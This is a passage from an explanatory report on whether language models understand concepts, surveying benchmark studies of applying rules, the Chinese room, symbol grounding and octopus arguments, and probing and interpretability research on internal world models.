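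Models did worse on a harder self-check. They wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered these and graded their own answers. The average failure score was 0.62 on the same scale, and o3-mini scored 0.66. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a model may overlook its own mistakes. But they sometimes asked the model to put a subtle error in an answer, so the score also counts failures to write a convincingly wrong answer.

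### Recognising a correct definition

A model that can write a good definition may not be able to recognise one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each, deleting a phrase from 2,678 and swapping words in the other 1,940. They then asked models whether each definition, true or false, was correct. The models had trouble accepting the real definitions but caught the subtle changes, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

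| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Most of the models rejected nearly everything, often citing faults that did not exist, so the high rejection rates for false definitions are weak evidence of understanding on their own. A model that rejected everything would average 50%.

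The test has a serious problem, however, because the prompt printed in the paper contains the definition but not the term. One definition, for example, describes a variable that sets how a neural network is built and trained. A model that sees only this has to guess that the term is "hyperparameter", and could fairly reject the definition because it fits other things too. Strictness also explains part of the result. When Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of the correct definitions that GPT-5.2 had rejected with reasoning switched on, they found its criticism accurate in 62% of cases, though it required more of a definition than the standard does.

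Some errors in the other direction look like mistakes a knowledgeable person would make when reading quickly. The standard describes standby redundancy as keeping spare elements idle until a primary element fails. GPT-5.2 accepted a false version that left out the primary element, but included that element in its own explanation. The model knew the concept well enough to fill in the missing part and did not notice that the definition had omitted it.

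### Right answers from unintended rules

People can disagree about whether a verbal definition is correct, so Melanie Mitchell's group has mostly used grid puzzles, where every cell of the answer is right or wrong. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built many ARC-style puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver that understands a concept should solve most of the puzzles based on it. People did far better than the machines of the time, including GPT-4. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) reported that the version of GPT-4 that could see images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

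Two years later, models' scores had caught up with people's, at least on text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC tests to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 produced the right grid 75.6% of the time when the grids were written as rows of digits and it could use a Python interpreter. People, who saw the grids as coloured pictures, got 73% right.

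The researchers also asked the models to state their rules in words, and sorted the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the task is to pick out the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer. But "second smallest" makes sense only because the model receives each colour as a digit. Renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer, although the puzzle would look the same to a person.

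About 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Counting only correct grids therefore overstates how often models find the intended concept.

The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were unclear or missing. If all of these people had used an unintended rule, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also did not see the puzzles as numbers, and Beger and colleagues accept that they might take similar shortcuts if they did. They say they are challenging the assumption that a high score proves humanlike abstraction. The models' rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the tests, a model's rule got the same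 classification all three times in only about 55% of cases.

With images, by contrast, grid accuracy understated how often the models found the intended concept. With access to Python, o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly, but 40.0% of its rules expressed the intended concept. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often struggled to read even the size of the grid. As with the Raven's puzzles described earlier, poor vision accounted for much of the apparent weakness in reasoning.

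### Five uses of one rule

In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the two lines of work by testing whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can use its rule in other ways. The miniature puzzle near the start of this report, whose rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, can illustrate the five uses:

- Definition: write a program that mirrors any grid. The researchers then run the program on hundreds of grids.
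- Classification: look at five pairs of grids and say which pairs follow the rule. A single mistake fails the puzzle.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- Inversion: start from an output and find an input that would produce it.

The study used 400 public ARC puzzles and 50 newly written ones, called P-ARC. Every test was run twice, and a puzzle counted as fully solved only if the model passed all five uses.

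| Model | Public puzzles: output grid | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: output grid | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Gemini and Claude score similarly on the usual test but are 20 points apart on all five uses. Kimi has the lowest score for public output grids but scores nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the five uses. An ordinary ARC score evidently misses much of what the five uses measure.

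Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses of a concept. If a model passed each use 84% of the time and the results were independent, it would pass all five 42% of the time. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4's pass rates for the separate uses ranged from 74% to 85%. Multiplying those rates gives 34%, but GPT-5.4 passed all five uses 46.6% of the time because some puzzles are easier across all the uses.

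Beger and colleagues examined whether varied tests expose failures that repeating one test would miss, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. Testing each use once found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times found at least one in 20.2%. Most of that difference came from generation, and without it the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures found by testing all five uses on these puzzles therefore reflected ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 fully solved 185 of the public puzzles on one run and 188 on the other, but only 146 on both.

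The most quoted evidence for potemkins here concerns self-contradiction. Since the definition is a program, the researchers could run it and compare its results with the model's other answers. On public puzzles where the program got the puzzle's own examples right, the model's other answer matched the program's result 99.1% of the time when that answer was correct, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong.

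The second figure is less damning than it sounds. Any wrong answer must disagree with a program that is entirely correct, so much of the disagreement is built in. The low figure does rule out, for most of the errors, that the model was consistently applying a slightly different rule. But it doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves, which depends on the number of errors. From the paper's counts, about 9% of the answers that followed a correct definition were wrong on public puzzles, and about 24% on the new ones.

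Each test also took place in a fresh context, so the model couldn't see the program it had written and had to work out the rule from the examples every time. A wrong answer after a correct definition could mean that the model found the rule again but misapplied it, or that it failed to find the rule again. PotARCin can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the model its own correct program before the other four tests would make it possible to tell them apart.

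The 1–8% scores on the new puzzles need particular care because there was no formal human study. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague who tried it produced the right grid. This shows that a person can solve the puzzle, but not how many people would pass all five uses. Some rules are also ambiguous, so a pair of grids that breaks the official rule may follow another rule that fits the examples equally well, and a model that accepts the pair loses the point. The hardest false pairs came from people's mistaken solutions, which models accepted 47% to 71% of the time on the new puzzles.

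The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings, which probably lowered their scores a lot. Claude's score for all five uses on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the researchers allowed it no reasoning. However, the models' training data probably included many of the public puzzles, which would inflate the scores. All five models predate GPT-6.

### Consistency on new puzzles

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked at reliability more directly in *ConceptARC at Scale*. In November 2026 they released 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, built around the ConceptARC concepts. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

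If the model had either fully grasped each rule or missed it entirely, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result was between these two, so the model seems to have grasped some rules firmly and many more only partly or unreliably. Faulty puzzles can't explain much of the inconsistency, because on 69% of the puzzles at least one of the models solved all ten grids.

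Qwen3.5-27B was also weaker on some concepts than others, scoring 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid, 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. Mondorf and colleagues did find that the model's internal representations group puzzles by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, but they haven't shown that the model relies on this grouping when it answers.

Three examples may be too few for some systems. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, that rose to 58%. A network trained only on these puzzles is a poor proxy for a large language model, but the result shows that a system given too few examples can appear unable to form a concept.

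### Finding a rule or applying it

One way to separate finding a rule from applying it is to hand the model the rule. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, did this with invented animals. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that a single example never settles what a new word means. Suppose a picture shows a cat-shaped animal with a woolly texture and a striped pattern, and the model learns only that this is an example of the new concept. The concept could be the shape, the wool or the stripes. Pictures of non-examples narrow it down. If $V(I)$ is the set of attributes in picture $I$, $I^+$ is the example and the $I_j^-$ are the non-examples, the attributes still in the running are

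$\{\, a \in V(I^+) : a \notin V(I_j^-)\ \text{for every}\ j \,\}$

A woolly non-example rules out wool, and a striped one rules out stripes, which leaves the shape. The model then classifies new pictures as examples or non-examples of the concept. The score averages its accuracy on the two groups, so guessing scores 50%.

Sixteen open-weight models could apply a rule they were given but mostly couldn't discover it themselves. When the researchers told them which attribute defined the concept, 13 scored 100% and two more scored about 98%. When the models had to find the attribute, they scored between 51% and 67%, even though the prompt said it was a shape, a texture or a pattern.

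Some of the models' errors came from misreading the pictures. When the researchers also gave the models a correct list of the attributes in every picture, leaving only the elimination to do, the largest version of InternVL3.5 scored 96%, so its main weakness was vision. The largest version of Gemma 4 scored 85% and that of Qwen3-VL 78%, so they still made mistakes with the logic.

This places the fault at a different step from the usual reading of PotARCin, in which models state a rule and then fail to use it. Checking whether an animal is cat-shaped is much easier than transforming a grid without a single wrong cell, so perfect application in the first task is weak evidence about the second. But every PotARCin test required the model to find the rule from scratch, so some of its apparent failures to use a rule may have been failures to find it too.

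Stories about what people know show more clearly that a model can have knowledge without using it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested small models on short stories in which a character is unaware of something. In a made-up story of the same kind, several eggs in a closed carton are broken, and Ana carries the carton to the till. One question is whether she knows the eggs are broken, and another is whether she will pay or complain.

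Llama-3.1-8B answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4% of the time and the second kind 28.9% of the time. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one, probably by predicting what someone who knew about the eggs would do. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, the score rose to 63.2% without additional training. The model had the relevant information but wasn't using it to make the prediction.

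Showing Llama a solved example only partly fixed the problem. Its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another set of stories, in which beliefs change over time, Saxena and colleagues gave three models accurate tables of the characters' mental states. The models still answered only 14.5% to 42.2% of the questions correctly. Either these models lack some of the reasoning that the longer stories need, or the tables were the wrong kind of help. The largest of the three has 20 billion weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about leading systems.

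The invented animals also provide some evidence about newer commercial models. Ogata and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon without supplying the rule. When told to consider shape, texture and pattern, the two models scored 89% and 90%, far above the open-weight models. Without that hint, they scored 71% and 75%. Ogata and colleagues take the difference to mean that even leading models have trouble working out which possibilities to consider. Part of the difference may be due to ambiguity in the shorter prompt, which did not state that a single attribute defined the concept. "Cat-shaped and woolly" also fits the pictures in the example above.

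A more natural test used photographs of 297 real species that biologists had first described in 2025 or later. Without a hint, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 86% and Gemini 4 Argon 85%. Both fell to about 76% when the non-examples came from the same genus as the new species, where species can be hard to tell apart.

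## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

A model that learns a new species from photographs has some contact, through a camera, with the animals it names, but most of what a language model knows comes from text. Three well-known arguments conclude that text or symbols alone can't give a system understanding. They differ on whether the missing element is intentionality (the property that makes a thought about something), contact with the things that words name, or access to what speakers intend.

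### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

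He imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more sheets, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. In outline, the argument is:

1. In the room, he does everything that a computer running the program does.
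2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He believes brains understand because of their biology, though some other material might have the same causal powers. His objection would still apply to current models even though they are neural networks, because he argues that a program simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese either.

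The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a process inside a person can't understand anything the person doesn't, which isn't obvious. Someone could work through a chess program by hand, with the moves coded as numbers, and never realise that the numbers were chess moves, yet the procedure would still play good chess. Searle could reply that playing chess well isn't the same as understanding it. He does point out that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is over whether good answers are evidence of understanding.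 So the thought experiment doesn't refute the systems reply, though that reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols they can't read. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard, though cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, using a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that learning it as a first language this way would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position as the first-language learner.

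Harnad argues that some symbols must get their meaning from something that isn't a symbol, because the shapes of symbols are arbitrary and definitions connect symbols only to other symbols. In his proposed solution, a learner finds the features in its sensory input that distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. It does the same for "stripes". If it then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. On his account, only a basic stock of words has to be linked directly to sensory input, and the rest can get their meaning through descriptions.

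People often refer to things they couldn't recognise. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Likewise, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech but still mean elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who can tell the difference.

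The words in a model's training text have the same history as the words people use, so a model's words may refer to the same things. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Children seem to have this intention, unlike ants whose trails happen to spell out a sentence. Models are a harder case, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether they belong to the community.

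Harnad could reply that Luke already knows how to apply thousands of other words, such as "person". To answer this kind of objection, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. They think most people would accept that Izzy was referring to real things if he learned to write fluent messages. Perhaps they would, but that may be because Izzy has a human brain and writes that he wants to get out. Their reply also concerns what words refer to, not what a system can do. A model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model couldn't pick one out of a pile of fruit.

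### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument directly at language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey:

$M \subseteq E \times I$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intentions, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A text-only learner is given expressions from $E$ but never the intentions paired with them, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation from any amount of text.

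In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear then chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

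Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the case against learning meaning from text assumes that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. We could also recognise a piece of glass as a postage stamp, or a pheromone that ants used to pay for their post, without having met anything like them. Something is a postage stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of evidence about those relations.

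Experiments give some support for this. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had largely learned which colours are close to which. Patel and Pavlick then showed that a few examples linking words to actual colours were enough for models to match the relations they had learned to those between real colours. Text had supplied most of the relations, but the models still needed a few outside examples to identify which colour was which.

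Relations alone can't always determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people on both planets connect "water" with the same ideas, but they are talking about different substances. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one aspect of meaning that matters for some concepts. They also concede that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they deny that this leaves it with no meanings at all.

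### Images, video and action

Adding cameras and robot arms would affect the arguments differently:

| Argument | What is missing | Would cameras and arms help? | Would the lack show in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Intentionality | No, their signals would just be more symbols | Not necessarily |
| Harnad | A link between basic words and things | Yes, if the system learned to recognise the things | Yes, it couldn't identify them |
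| Bender and Koller | Access to speakers' intentions | Yes, as far as the new data revealed them | Yes, on a sensitive enough test |

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings, and accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. Leading models now train on such pairs. In the earlier test with photographs of newly described species, the models mostly succeeded at a version of the task that the octopus couldn't do, which was to match a new word to the things it names.

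Adding video to a model's training data might help less than one would expect. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and an experiment in which babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by listening to a live speaker but not to recordings. They think children need to share attention with another person to learn a language. Still, language models become fluent from web text, which no child does, so children are an uncertain guide to what a model can learn from passive data.

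Paired words and pictures may not be essential either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that systems trained separately on different kinds of data develop similar semantic structures. If the structures are similar enough, researchers could match them without paired examples, as they have already matched word representations from two languages without a dictionary.

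Bender and Koller admit that if translation learned without paired sentences became as accurate as translation learned with them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who responds this way to every new success no longer treats performance as evidence of understanding, and is defending something close to Searle's position.

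### Does a lack of grounding cause failures?

Searle's argument doesn't imply that AI will fail at any job, so the lack of understanding he describes is a barrier only if the definition of AGI requires understanding as well as performance. The other two arguments do imply failures. Most obviously, a system without senses can't identify objects. Under the Hendrycks definition, where vision and hearing each count for 10%, a text-only system couldn't score above 80%. But developers can fix this by adding image and audio inputs, so it isn't much of an obstacle to AI in general.

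Bender and Koller also made the riskier prediction that no pure language model could do sums such as three plus five. When they gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the words "Three plus five equals", none of its five continuations gave eight as the answer. They also asked it for help with the bear, and one of its suggestions was to punch the animal and run to the store. But in 2020 GPT-3, which OpenAI also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers, and a current chatbot gives much more sensible advice about the bear. GPT-2's mistakes were therefore poor evidence about the limits of learning from text, although current chatbots can't settle the matter because their training usually includes more than text prediction.

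Bender and Koller expected a text-only system to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. Van Duijn and colleagues report that current models can pass the test, though a longer or more expert interrogation might still catch them. Passing is also weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because people readily supply the meaning themselves, as A did when she accepted the octopus's praise. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

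A better test makes the meaning of an instruction conflict with familiar word patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test by describing invented languages with rare or unheard-of features to several models, without showing any sample output. Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and many people now use it for the idea that models only reproduce surface patterns. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules, whereas a system limited to surface patterns should have drifted back towards ordinary language. Some translations matched a complicated answer key exactly.

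Performance varied a lot between models, and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim to have found human-like understanding. The right answers were text, so a model could produce them without being able to connect any word to an object. The experiment is evidence that models know more than which words tend to occur together, so it supports conceptual role theory more than it answers Harnad's objection.

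Grounding might matter more for physical knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how firmly to grip a ripe tomato. A system trained only on text should be worst at this kind of knowledge. The visual weaknesses described earlier, such as misreading the size of a grid, occurred in models that had trained on images. They suggest poor perception, which better training might repair, rather than words that lack any connection with the world.

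### Where the debate stands

Language-technology researchers split about evenly on whether a system trained only on text could understand language, according to a 2022 survey cited by Van Duijn and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models may have what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its object, even if they lack reference to the object itself. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects both "they think like humans" and "they have no understanding at all", and recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably.

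That is good advice for anyone who defines AGI by performance, but it doesn't address what happens inside the models. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues report extensive behavioural evidence on linguistic understanding and growing evidence about internal representations, but little evidence on whether models use those representations. If meaning comes from conceptual role, evidence about use matters most, because a relation that a model stores but never uses plays no role in its thinking.

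## Do models form an internal picture of how the world works?

A world model is a working internal picture of some part of the world. To establish that an AI model has one, researchers have to show that the picture exists and that the AI model's answers depend on it. LeCun and Pearl both doubt that predicting text produces a proper world model.

### Reading and rewriting a game board

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from these numbers. If the fact is a quantity $z$, such as a planet's distance from the sun, the simplest probe looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

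$\sum_i (w \cdot h_i + b - z_i)^2$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations for input *i*. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about $z$ in a simple form.

The best-known example is a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The training data contained only the names of squares, with no board or rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li's group then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from the model's internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on a network with random weights.

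The researchers also edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, for example with one black disc turned white. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when that board could not occur in a real game. The model was therefore using its internal board to choose moves.

Li's probes were small neural networks because the simplest kind of probe had failed. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the simplest kind did work when it classified pieces as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. Their result shows that researchers can miss a representation by looking for it in the wrong terms.

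These methods can also find an internal picture that isn't there. In 2009 scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions because it ran a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The Othello result holds up fairly well by this standard, since the trained network did far better than the random one and the edits changed its moves.

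### Following an answer through a large model

Othello has only 64 squares, and Li's group knew what to look for, which researchers studying a large language model usually don't. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features affected each other and the answer. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by editing that model's activations.

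One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph showed these steps:

1. "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city.
3. Together, these two groups of features made "Austin" the most likely next word.

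When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that. But the model also used a direct shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route through Texas.

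Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), used a different method to test 50 two-step questions. One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found it represented in the model's middle layers. When they replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When a swap failed, the model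 may have reached its answer by another route, or the edit may have missed part of the representation.

The study also found representations that were present but did not affect the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A probe would have found "Spanish" in both cases but couldn't have shown that it affected only the choice of author.

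Nobody can fully explain how a large model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms, which had proved difficult. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

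Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still need to learn how the neurons work together. For now, they can sometimes show that a model has a certain representation and uses it. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

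### Good orbits, bad gravity

Another approach is to see what a model does when it has to learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he knew that their orbits were ellipses. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems.

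The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the correct forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. One of them was

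$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$

which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data. Within each system, the force then varied only with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

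Their more general test is called an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on one kind of rule when the data fit many. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Because the labels are random, no prediction for an unlabelled board is right or wrong. But a model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reached the same one. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat{m}_D$ is the model after training on the labels $D$, the test measures

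$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$

A second test checks that the model can give different labels to different boards, since a model that always output 1 would pass the first test.

A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without this earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it didn't need to distinguish them to predict legal moves.

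These scores understate what the model had learned. It learned to tell which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the transformer without earlier training, so it must have encoded a lot of information about the board. A low score on the probe shows that a model doesn't generalise according to the world model the researchers proposed. The model may be using a rougher one, or a different one that nobody has tested.

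### Why the model stopped at Kepler

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa's group had set up the model. The group divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model no initial information about which bins were next to each other. After training, the model still had only a distorted map of space, which matters because gravity depends on distance.

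Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on a planet's coordinates, given as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the model was given 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When it was given only two, they could read the force instead (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how it is moving.

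The version that fitted ellipses made better predictions, so training a model to predict orbits did not favor Newton's method, even though that method would be more useful for other tasks.

The experiment doesn't show that the second transformer had learned Newton's theory. The sun's pull had the same strength in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the network would use the force in a new task.

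Large language models, unlike Vafa's orbit model, were trained on text about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, along with 10 of the 450 forces in each system, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt said that the positions were from a solar system but didn't say that the numbers to predict were forces. These models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, much as models in earlier tests could define a concept but not use it. However, the test was small, and writing out hundreds of predictions in one answer is an awkward way to test understanding of physics.

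### Understanding without a single seat

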